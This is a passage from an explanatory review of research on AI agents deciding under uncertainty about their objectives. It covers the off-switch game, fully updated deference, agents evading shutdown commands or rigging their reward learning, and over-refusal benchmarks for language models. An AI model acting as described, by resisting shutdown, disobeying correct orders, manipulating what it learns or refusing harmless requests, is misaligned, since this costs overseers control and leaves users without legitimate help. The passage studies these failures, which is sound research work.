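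The penalties for asking questions also add up. If each question loses the storage agent 2 points, it does better to ask two questions about different parts of the folder than to archive everything, but archiving everything is better than asking three. In the forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut down each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of games in which a robot helps a person whose goals it has to infer. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down.) Freedman and Gleave point out that people judge small steps more reliably than long plans, so getting more reliable answers means asking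 more questions.

An agent can lose more by waiting for approval when other agents are involved. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents that would each defer on their own will also defer as a group. If two rivals each expect the other to act without approval, both may do so to avoid losing an advantage.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the off-switch game as a special case of a longer interaction in which an agent repeatedly chooses between acting and asking. The agent learns from its rewards when to ask, so its deference doesn't depend on built-in doubt about the person's goals.

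### People who make mistakes

Deferring to someone who judges badly can be worse than not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off-switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

To model human error, they assume that the person allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is then

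σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if someone overruled it just as often but at random. The case for deferring is stronger when the robot is more uncertain and the person is more reliable.

When the gain is negative, the robot doesn't ask. It acts if μ is positive and switches itself off if μ is negative. An unreliable overseer can therefore push an agent towards either inaction or unsupervised action, depending on the agent's initial view of the proposal. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

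The error model underestimates how often users make mistakes on important decisions. With a β of 5, the user would approve a deletion worth 10 points 88 per cent of the time, but would almost never approve one that lost 200. But someone who clicks through requests without reading them makes mistakes however high the stakes are. If the user answers wrongly with a fixed probability e, asking for permission to delete is worth 9 × (1 − e) − 20 × e, or 9 − 29e, before subtracting a penalty for the interruption. If that penalty is 2, the agent should archive instead of asking for permission to delete once e exceeds 6 per cent.

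*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses a person's orders to infer her preferences. If the second robot has an accurate model of the person, it does at least as well on average, and it does better whenever she is not perfectly rational. It must sometimes disobey her to gain this advantage. The more erratic she is, the larger the advantage eventually becomes, although the robot learns more slowly because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

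### A wrong model of what people want

Disobedience is much riskier when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that followed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant things obeyed more often than they would have with the right model, and still did better than robots that always obeyed.

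The reason is that this kind of robot follows an order only if some objective it considers would make that order best. Suppose the storage agent has never heard of legal holds and considers only H1 and H2. Archiving is better than doing nothing under both. If the user tells it to leave the files alone, that order isn't best under either hypothesis, so the agent treats it as a mistake and archives the files anyway. If there is a legal hold, it loses 50 points, which it could have avoided by obeying.

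Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to test whether its model of a person's preferences is missing considerations. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks how often it would have chosen the same action if that order had been its only evidence of what the person wants. With the right model and a suitable way of estimating preferences, it should nearly always agree with the order, so frequent disagreement is a sign that it should keep obeying. After a trial of ten orders, a simulated robot that used the test did better than one that didn't when its model had gaps, and equally well when its model had none. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

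A programming error can eliminate an agent's incentive to defer to a person. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which the person can earn at most 2 points. In 10 per cent of cases, the agent's reward function contains a sign error that can make a loss of 50 points look like a gain of 54. The error matters in half of those cases, so it lowers the person's score by 2.5 points on average. Her expected score is therefore negative whatever orders she gives.

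Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty agent is certain that continuing is better and ignores the command. The off-switch theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that the agent's beliefs about the person's goals are correct given the evidence.

Carey finds that hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command does help. The person can order a modest action worth 1 point and shut down any agent that does something else, which yields an expected 0.9 points. But a faulty agent may learn to avoid situations in which anyone can give the command. A large reward for shutting down would remove that motive, but it would also make a sound agent shut down when it should be working. Setting the reward equal to what the agent expects from continuing works only if the agent loses something by avoiding the command. If avoiding the command brings even a tiny benefit, the faulty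 agent will avoid it.

### Fully updated deference

Even an agent with well-calibrated doubts may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes this objection, which MIRI researchers raised to using moral uncertainty to make an AI accept correction. If people's behaviour reveals the right objective, an agent can learn it by watching them, and once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it expects to reach that point, it also has a reason to resist shutdown now.

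Suppose an agent thinks two objectives are equally likely to be right. A compromise between them is worth 30 whichever is right. If the agent shuts down, people will achieve 60 under the right objective without it. The agent could achieve 90 if it knew which objective was right. If it must either act on its present beliefs or shut down, it shuts down, because 60 is more than 30. But if it can stay on and find out which objective is right before acting, it expects 90, so it resists being shut down.

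Freedman and Gleave describe a milder case. A robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. It proposes the first, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot has learned that the first action is bad, but it may have 99 rounds left to try the second, so it stays on. They fix this by letting the person reply "wait" as well as "shut down". The robot can then infer from an order to shut down that neither action is worth trying.

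In the original off-switch game, the robot's only evidence about the objective is the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of evidence might disable its off switch, learn about the objective from those sources and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources as a third condition for the robot to defer to the person, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a reasonably rational overseer.

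Designers could try to make the agent believe that it can't learn the objective by watching people. Arbital points out that this undermines the case for deferring, which depends on people's choices reflecting the right objective. And an agent that expects to learn nothing more acts as if it were certain of the objective.

One reply is that nothing is lost when an agent stops deferring after learning the right objective, because it no longer needs correcting. The objection therefore depends on the agent settling on a wrong objective. Arbital states this assumption explicitly, saying that nobody knows how to specify initial hypotheses that would reliably lead an AI to the right values. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure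 only about the colour. Such an AI would have a reason to ask people about colours, but not to heed their objections to the paperclips.

This makes fully updated deference a longer-term version of Carey's problem. Defenders of objective uncertainty can treat the choice of hypotheses as a separate problem that designers have to solve anyway. But critics want a shutdown button because designers may fail to solve that problem, and their objection is sound for a button with that purpose.

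Freedman and Gleave are less worried about agents that fall slightly short of full deference. In their examples, an agent that ignores an order to shut down usually pauses or looks for more information instead of carrying out the plan that the person rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree but have not shown how much safety the intermediate degrees provide. *The Veto Variable* notes that Thornley's proposal, which relies on incomplete preferences, avoids the problem because it does not require the agent to be uncertain about its objective.

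### When the agent knows something the person does not

The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep the perfectly rational person and the free answers. In their File Deletion Game, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the assistant knows whether its code is of the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

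| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. Across both versions, they average 1 point.

The user and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant sometimes loses a point that the user could have saved, although both want the same thing and neither has made a mistake. Asking every time would lose more points, because the user would often refuse legacy code that would have worked.

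Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't, and never needs to defer if the person knows nothing relevant that it doesn't. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the agent ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the user see the full version number instead of just the first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant then asks about only one of its two types of code instead of both.

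Enough communication can solve the problem. If the assistant could tell the user which type of code it had, it could always defer, and the average payoff in the original game would be 2. But limited communication is less dependable. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the agent one more possible message changes it from always asking to hardly ever asking.

An agent can warn a person about an action by asking about it. In an off-switch example from *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), where asking carries a penalty, the agent does best to ask only when it knows of a condition that makes its proposed action harmful. The person can then infer the danger from the request and stop the action. If the agent also asked when the action was good, it would at best incur the penalty for no benefit and at worst lead the person to block the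 action.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a goal in its own right. Its agent has five objectives, in order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off-switch, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. Their weights differ enough that success at the task cannot make up for a failure to defer. The paper proves that such an agent defers in a single round of the game with private information. The paper also gives an upper bound on the probability of a safety violation over many steps when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly.

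Putting deference first gives up some value for reliability. If the assistant in the File Deletion Game could not describe its code, this would reduce the average from 1.75 to 1. That loss may be reasonable when an unauthorised action could do much more damage than it does in this game.

### Avoiding the answer

An agent may also avoid asking because the answer would give it a harder objective. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their objective while pursuing it. In the paper's small grid world, an agent asks its parents which career to pursue. If the answer is banker, reaching a pile of money earns 10. If it is doctor, reaching a stethoscope earns 1. Each step subtracts 0.1. The first answer the agent hears fixes its objective, and until then the two careers have equal weight.

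In the "ask no questions" example, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The standard agent goes straight to the money without asking and expects a reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, but its reward is −0.1 under the objective its parents would have given it. An agent that cannot influence what it learns goes to the stethoscope and gets a reward of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

The standard agent knows what its parents would say, but its objective depends on what it has heard, so this knowledge leaves the weights at one half each. If the weights were credences about which career was right, the knowledge would already have shifted them to doctor, and the agent would gain nothing by avoiding its parents.

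A storage agent would have the same incentive if its designer told it to assume H1 until the user said otherwise. Deleting the files without asking would score 10 under this rule, even if the agent knew that the user needed them. Asking first would score 2, because the agent would then have to archive the files and take the penalty for interrupting the user. The agent would therefore act recklessly even though it wasn't overconfident about what the user wanted.

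Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choices can change the objective it will learn on average. Riggable agents can also ask questions they don't need to. In another example, the agent knows that its mother would answer "banker" and its father "doctor". It walks to its mother to hear the answer it wants, then collects the money and earns 9.5 points. Going straight to the money would be better under both objectives. An agent that already counted its mother's answer as correct would do this and earn 9.9.

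Preventing the agent from changing the average is not enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to want the opposite side to win. It makes this switch because losing on purpose is easier than winning, yet it is still equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win.

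A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the objective the agent learns depends only on facts outside its control. Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by giving the agent the objective it would have learned if it had followed a fixed policy. For example, designers could tell the agent to pursue whatever goal they would have written down in an hour's time if they had never switched it on. The agent could not change that goal by writing the message itself.

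This requires designers to define the process precisely in advance, including what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. Protecting the agent's learning from manipulation can therefore conflict with letting people correct it later.

### Guarantees for agents that ask for help

Asking can also let an agent learn about dangerous actions without trying them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that faces a long series of situations and can ask a mentor what to do in each. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe then, so the product of the payoffs is the agent's overall chance of survival. The agent never observes these payoffs, and it needs to know only what the mentor would do, not why an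 action is safe.

The first result is that if the share of steps on which the agent asks falls towards zero, the agent is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where the right action in one gives no information about the right action in the others. An agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a small risk of catastrophe, and over enough steps these risks make one nearly certain.

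The second result is positive but needs two assumptions. The mentor's action in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations, and the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks the mentor falls towards zero. The algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method, but asks when a situation is too different from any in which the mentor took the action it is considering.

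The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on questions over T steps grows roughly as T raised to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that allows about 100,000 questions in a million steps when n is 1, and about 720,000 when n is 10. An agent might need far fewer questions than these upper limits, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

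An agent that could safely do nothing would easily avoid catastrophe, but Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards when its actions have permanent effects. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* proves that it can, under similar assumptions. The agent starts with no knowledge of the world, can't start over and may never see the same situation twice. The agent's average reward per step still approaches the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often. Without help or some other assumption, no agent can be guaranteed to do this, because one untried action might lead to permanently high rewards and another to permanently low ones, and the agent couldn't tell which was which.

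Both guarantees compare the agent with its mentor and assume that the mentor answers whenever asked. If the storage agent's mentor routinely deleted files under legal hold, the agent could do the same and still satisfy the theorem.

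## Whether doing nothing is a safe default

Many cautious rules assume that an agent can safely do nothing while it waits for an answer. Maximin and Bewley's inertia both left the storage agent idle, impact penalties often use inaction as their baseline, and the off-switch game gives shutdown a value of zero. These choices are reasonable only if inaction does little damage.

More exactly, the loss from inaction must be small under every objective the agent takes seriously. Let L₁ be the difference between the best available payoff under the first hypothesis and the payoff from doing nothing, and define L₂ to Lₙ in the same way. Then, with p₁ to pₙ as the agent's credences,

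expected loss from doing nothing ≤ p₁L₁ + … + pₙLₙ ≤ the largest L

If every L is small, the agent can't lose much by waiting, even if its credences are badly wrong. In the storage example, the three losses from waiting are 10, 4 and 0 points, while deletion could lose 200. Doing nothing is safe there in that sense, although asking is still better.

The condition fails if the full disk would crash the user's database overnight, at a loss of 100 under every hypothesis. An agent that could only delete the files or leave them should delete them, because −11 is better than −100. A maximin agent would still do nothing, accepting a certain loss of 100 to avoid a one in ten chance of losing 200.

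Suppose a self-driving car does not know which of two exits its passenger wants, and a wrong guess would add ten minutes to the journey. In a car park, it can stop for a minute and ask, which is better than guessing and losing five minutes on average. On a motorway, stopping in the lane might carry a 1 per cent chance of a collision as bad as losing 10,000 minutes. That is an average loss of 100 minutes whichever exit the passenger wants, so the car should keep moving and take either one.

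Sometimes no option is safe. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) describes a hypothetical government deciding whether to impose a lockdown during a pandemic. The government has 0.3 credence in utilitarianism, 0.5 in a theory of social justice that protects the most vulnerable, and 0.2 in libertarianism.

| Option | Utilitarianism | Social justice | Libertarianism | Expected value |
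|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

Under libertarianism, doing nothing is the best option, and a full lockdown scores 60 points lower. Under social justice, doing nothing scores 40 points below the best option. Van de Poel doubts that such scores can be compared across theories, but inaction is not neutral between these two even on rankings alone, since only libertarianism ranks it first.

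### Waiting for better information

The case for waiting is much stronger when an action is irreversible and useful information is expected. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). People who preserve a wild area can still develop it later, but they may never be able to restore it once they do. Even someone indifferent to risk should therefore count the lost chance to use later information against developing now. The value of keeping that choice open is a form of *option value*.

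Suppose the storage agent can only delete the files or leave them alone, and its credence in H1 has risen to 0.96. The user will return tomorrow and tell the agent which hypothesis is true. Under H1, the free space is worth 5 points today and 5 points tomorrow.

- Delete today: 0.96 × (5 + 5) − 0.04 × 200 = 1.6
- Wait, then delete only if H1 is true: 0.96 × 5 = 4.8

An agent that ignored the user's return would compare the 1.6 points it expects from deleting the files today with the zero it gets from never deleting them, and would delete them. Waiting is better by 3.2 points, because it gives up 4.8 points of expected benefit on the first day but avoids an expected loss of 8.

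Changing the details can reverse this:

| Situation | Delete today | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The user returns tomorrow | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| The user returns, but 9 of the 10 points come from the first day | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| The user does not return, and the agent learns nothing | 1.6 | 0 |
| The user returns, but the full disk destroys other work worth 5 points overnight | 1.6 | −0.2 |

If the user might not return, waiting is better only if the chance of her return exceeds one third. Option value is therefore no reason for an agent to wait indefinitely without learning anything, as a pessimistic agent without a mentor may do. In the last row, waiting is also irreversible because the overnight loss is permanent.

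### Precaution against every risk

A precautionary principle is a rule that people should guard against possible harms before they have proof. Weak versions only rule out using a lack of certainty as an excuse for ignoring a serious threat. Strong versions require regulation whenever an activity might endanger health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive.

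The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids inaction as well as action, because both can create risks to health. A regulator that approves a new medicine quickly may expose patients to unknown side effects, while one that delays may let patients die for lack of treatment. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

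The storage example shows how easy this is to miss. A rule against any option that might lose a point forbids deleting, archiving and asking. It allows doing nothing only because the table gives inaction a payoff of zero. If doing nothing would let the database crash overnight, the rule forbids all four options, and what the agent does depends on its fallback.

Sunstein's objection does not apply to weak versions of the precautionary principle, or to rules that compare the risks on each side. He himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. But that principle does not help when both action and inaction could be catastrophic, as they were under the two versions of H4.

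### The paralysis argument

Some moral views favour inaction on principle, because they treat causing harm as worse than letting it happen. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, contend that such views imply that people should do as little as possible. They regard this conclusion as absurd and use it to challenge the views. Their targets are non-consequentialists, who think that some acts can be wrong even if they have the best results. The argument has six main premises:

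1. Ordinary acts have enormous remote effects. Driving to the supermarket, like helping the old lady across the road, can affect who is born, which gives the driver a causal role in any fatal car accidents those people later cause.
2. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing equal harm. Francis gives the example of knocking someone into a lake, which is worse than failing to rescue someone who is already drowning.
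3. The reasons against doing harm are also stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit.
4. The reasons for providing a benefit are no stronger, or not much stronger, than the reasons for letting someone else provide it.
5. When the results are uncertain, an agent should weight these reasons by their probability.
6. The agent has no more reason to expect remote harms or benefits if it acts than if it stays still, and these remote effects matter more than the foreseeable ones.

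The fourth premise prevents the remote benefits of acting from cancelling the extra weight of the harms. MacAskill and Mogensen defend it with a case in which you can use a vial of medicine to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five. You should clearly let the other person use it, so providing a benefit yourself can't count for much more than allowing someone else to provide it.

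Even a slight asymmetry between doing harm and allowing it can favour doing nothing. Suppose you expect 1,000 units of remote harm and 1,000 of remote benefit whether you drive to buy groceries or stay at home. If harm you do counts 10 per cent more than harm you allow, driving scores −1,100 + 1,000 = −100 before counting the groceries, and staying at home scores zero. The groceries would have to be worth more than 100 units to justify the trip.

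MacAskill and Mogensen compare ordinary life to a sealed box of enchanted dice. If you roll the dice, you earn a dollar. The roll also saves a life if the total is below average and kills someone otherwise. Most non-consequentialists would refuse to roll, because the chance of saving one person does not make up for the chance of killing another.

Critics have disputed several of these steps. James Lenman, who raised the problem of cluelessness, holds that effects nobody could foresee are normally irrelevant to whether an act is permissible. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no fixed probability can separate the foreseeable from the unforeseeable. If a risk of killing one person is just small enough to ignore, an equally small risk of killing a million is not. This rules out a fixed threshold but is less convincing against Lenman's broader point. Someone who presses a button that might kill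 a million people knows about a specific danger, whereas a shopper has no such information about the remote effects of driving.

Others deny that remote harms count as harms the agent *does*, because other people's choices usually intervene and the chain of causes is long and obscure. But it still seems wrong to sell weapons to a dictator who will use them on civilians, even if the dictator could buy them elsewhere. And someone who presses a button on a mysterious machine, knowing that it will kill a member of the audience, does harm however complicated the machinery is. These examples show that neither intervening choices nor a long, obscure chain of causes is enough to excuse an agent, but these features could still matter when the agent has no idea whom it might harm.

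A more promising reply is that the drive to the supermarket leaves nobody worse off in expectation, because it is as likely to help any given person as to hurt them. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, argues that when an action does not raise anyone's risk of harm in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. This removes the extra weight on remote harms but keeps it for acts like knocking people into lakes.

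MacAskill and Mogensen object to replies of this kind with the example of an ambulance controlled by an on-board computer. When the ambulance is carrying several patients, the computer will not let it stop for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to more deaths. They think the town would be wrong to use this ambulance, even though everyone there might be safer with it. The case is a real difficulty for Unruh's view. However, towns already accept ordinary ambulances, which sometimes kill pedestrians, because they make everyone safer on the whole. The objection may therefore depend on the ambulance being built to run people over, and a trip to the shops involves nothing like that.

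Another reply limits the special prohibition to harms that people intend or use as a means. The blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) points out that a shopper does neither. It also notes that most non-consequentialists object to causing some harms as side effects too, such as killing one person by driving over them on the way to rescue five. Under this reply, they would need another explanation for that judgement.

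Staying still can also do harm. In a case from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of someone, who will suffocate unless you move. If you stayed there, you would not merely be allowing this person to die. MacAskill and Mogensen consider the case unusual, but because of it they are not fully confident that their argument requires people to stay still. They suggest that it might instead require people to live without planning or intending anything, which would be hardly more attractive.

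Their solution is to act for the sake of the distant future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The expected benefits then also lie far in the future, and may be large enough to outweigh the harms. This would permit only lives devoted to that purpose, and perhaps not even those, because preventing extinction also helps bring about every harm that later generations suffer. If the harms an agent causes count much more than the benefits, a longer future could make the problem worse.

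The argument is therefore much better as an objection to a simple rule than as a reason to do nothing. A rule that gives extra weight to every harm an agent causes, however remote, will favour inaction more as the agent looks further ahead. Unruh's condition on risk is a plausible way to avoid this result while keeping the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

### Omission bias in people and language models

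People often prefer inaction without any such argument. *Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from inaction. In a 1990 experiment by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, people became more reluctant to vaccinate when the vaccine's risk was ambiguous.

The bias toward inaction is hard to measure with standard moral dilemmas. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, note that getting the better result in these dilemmas usually requires acting, while following a moral rule means doing nothing. Someone who does nothing might care about the rule or might simply prefer not to act.

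*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people. Dolan (2025) describes its four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1-Instruct and a representative US sample of 285 people answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models chose inaction more often than the people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. The second study found the same preference with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants. In the third, which used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum, the models again preferred inaction but the human participants did not.

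The models had a separate bias towards answering "no". 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. The two answers recommend opposite choices, so this bias is not a preference for inaction.

In the fourth study, Cheung and her co-authors compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the original model and a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not. This suggests that chatbot training produced the biases, at least in that family of models.

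*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the question is whether to tell the friend to do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model chose inaction twice, chose action twice, or favoured the same outcome both times.

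| Model | Inaction twice | Action twice | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Within the same family, larger models were less likely to choose inaction both times in a pair, and Gemini-2.0-Flash leaned towards action. These rates overstate how common the bias is, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which simulated advocates of five moral theories disagreed. The eight models averaged about 30 per cent on the selected scenarios and 17 per cent on a random sample of all valid scenarios. Prompts that told models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias, but the reduction sometimes came with more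 pairs in which a model chose action both times.

Choosing inaction twice is not always a mistake. Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it could consistently refuse both to order the deer's death and to prevent it. The same pattern is harder to defend in medical advice. In another of Lee and colleagues' examples, a model advises going ahead with surgery that is already scheduled but against arranging the same surgery for the same patient.

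"No" always means inaction in this test, so a model that merely favours the word "no" will appear to have omission bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models (2025)* found such a preference in an earlier generation of models. When English questions offered "yes" and "no" instead of the neutral labels A and B, the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model.

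Newer models differ widely in this respect. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it, varying the order and labels of the answers over 1.35 million trials. On a scale from −1 (always answering "no") to 1 (always answering "yes"), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with its reasoning mode off. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and the order of the answers for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model had almost no preference for rejecting what the question proposed.

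GPT-5.6-Luna showed the opposite pattern when it answered without extra reasoning. Its score on the simple yes-or-no comparison was only −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a preference of 0.42 for affirming whatever the question proposed. Claude Opus 5's biases were all small at its highest reasoning setting, but larger with reasoning off. The bias towards "no" therefore still exists, but it is no longer typical of every leading model.

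Huang's experiment measures how the form of a question affects the answer, not whether a model prefers inaction. Lee and colleagues measure that preference, but their eight main models include none of the leading systems of late 2026. A test of those systems would need to make "yes" mean inaction in half of the questions, to distinguish a preference for doing nothing from a preference for answering "yes" or "no".

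## Whether uncertainty explains over-refusal in language models

*Over-refusal* is a language model's refusal of a harmless request, and it looks like freezing. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix usually wants to avoid an accident, but very occasionally wants to cause one. A model that couldn't tell which kind of user it was serving might refuse both, which would be an overly cautious response to uncertainty about its objective.

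The same refusal could have other causes. Safety training might have taught the model to refuse whenever certain words appear, whatever the request means. Or the refusal might have come from a *classifier*, a separate program that the developer runs to block messages on some topics. A better rule for weighing objectives would help only if doubt about objectives causes the refusals.

### Measuring over-refusal

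Researchers measure over-refusal by sending models harmless requests that look harmful and counting the refusals. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 250 harmless prompts written by hand. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists 450 items because the test also includes unsafe prompts that resemble the harmless ones. Cui and colleagues released a much larger test, OR-Bench, in 2024. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories, which an automated process rewrote to seem toxic.

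Leading models now answer nearly all the harmless prompts in the older tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, pooled 7,664 prompts from ten public collections and sent each one to six models. Two models from other companies judged every reply, and Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only if both judges called it one. The table gives the share of prompts that each model itself refused. OR-Bench-Hard is a difficult subset of OR-Bench, FalseReject is a newer collection of harmless prompts, and StrongREJECT contains harmful ones.

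| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

The models differ in how well they tell harmless prompts from harmful ones, not just in how cautious they are. Gemini 3 Flash refused less than half as many of the harmless FalseReject prompts as GPT-5 mini did, but almost as many harmful prompts.

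The counting method also affects the results. A common shortcut is to search for phrases that usually begin refusals. Across all the prompts, this would raise GPT-5 mini's measured refusal rate from the judges' 20.9 per cent to 32.8 per cent, because the model often opens with such a phrase and then answers. It would lower Opus 5's rate from 11.5 per cent to 7.0 per cent, because Opus 5 declines more conversationally.

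Developers report much lower figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives an over-refusal rate of 0.09 per cent on prompts in seven languages about sensitive subjects that are appropriate to discuss. Jordan's 15.7 per cent on FalseReject is consistent with this, since FalseReject's prompts are meant to be hard for models to judge. Neither figure measures how often models over-refuse in everyday use.

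Opus 5's over-refusal rate rose to 0.47 per cent in the Claude app, where Anthropic adds its own instructions to every conversation. The share of harmful requests it handled safely also rose, from 96.3 to 98.5 per cent. The instructions may not account for all of the change, because the model always reasoned before answering in the app but only sometimes did so in the other test.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index in December. The index therefore combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. It draws on five tests, including a version of OR-Bench and a new test of whether refusals withstand common tricks. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and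 leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. This makes the scoring clearer, but an agent would have the most reason to doubt what a user wants in those areas.

### Refusals that the model does not make

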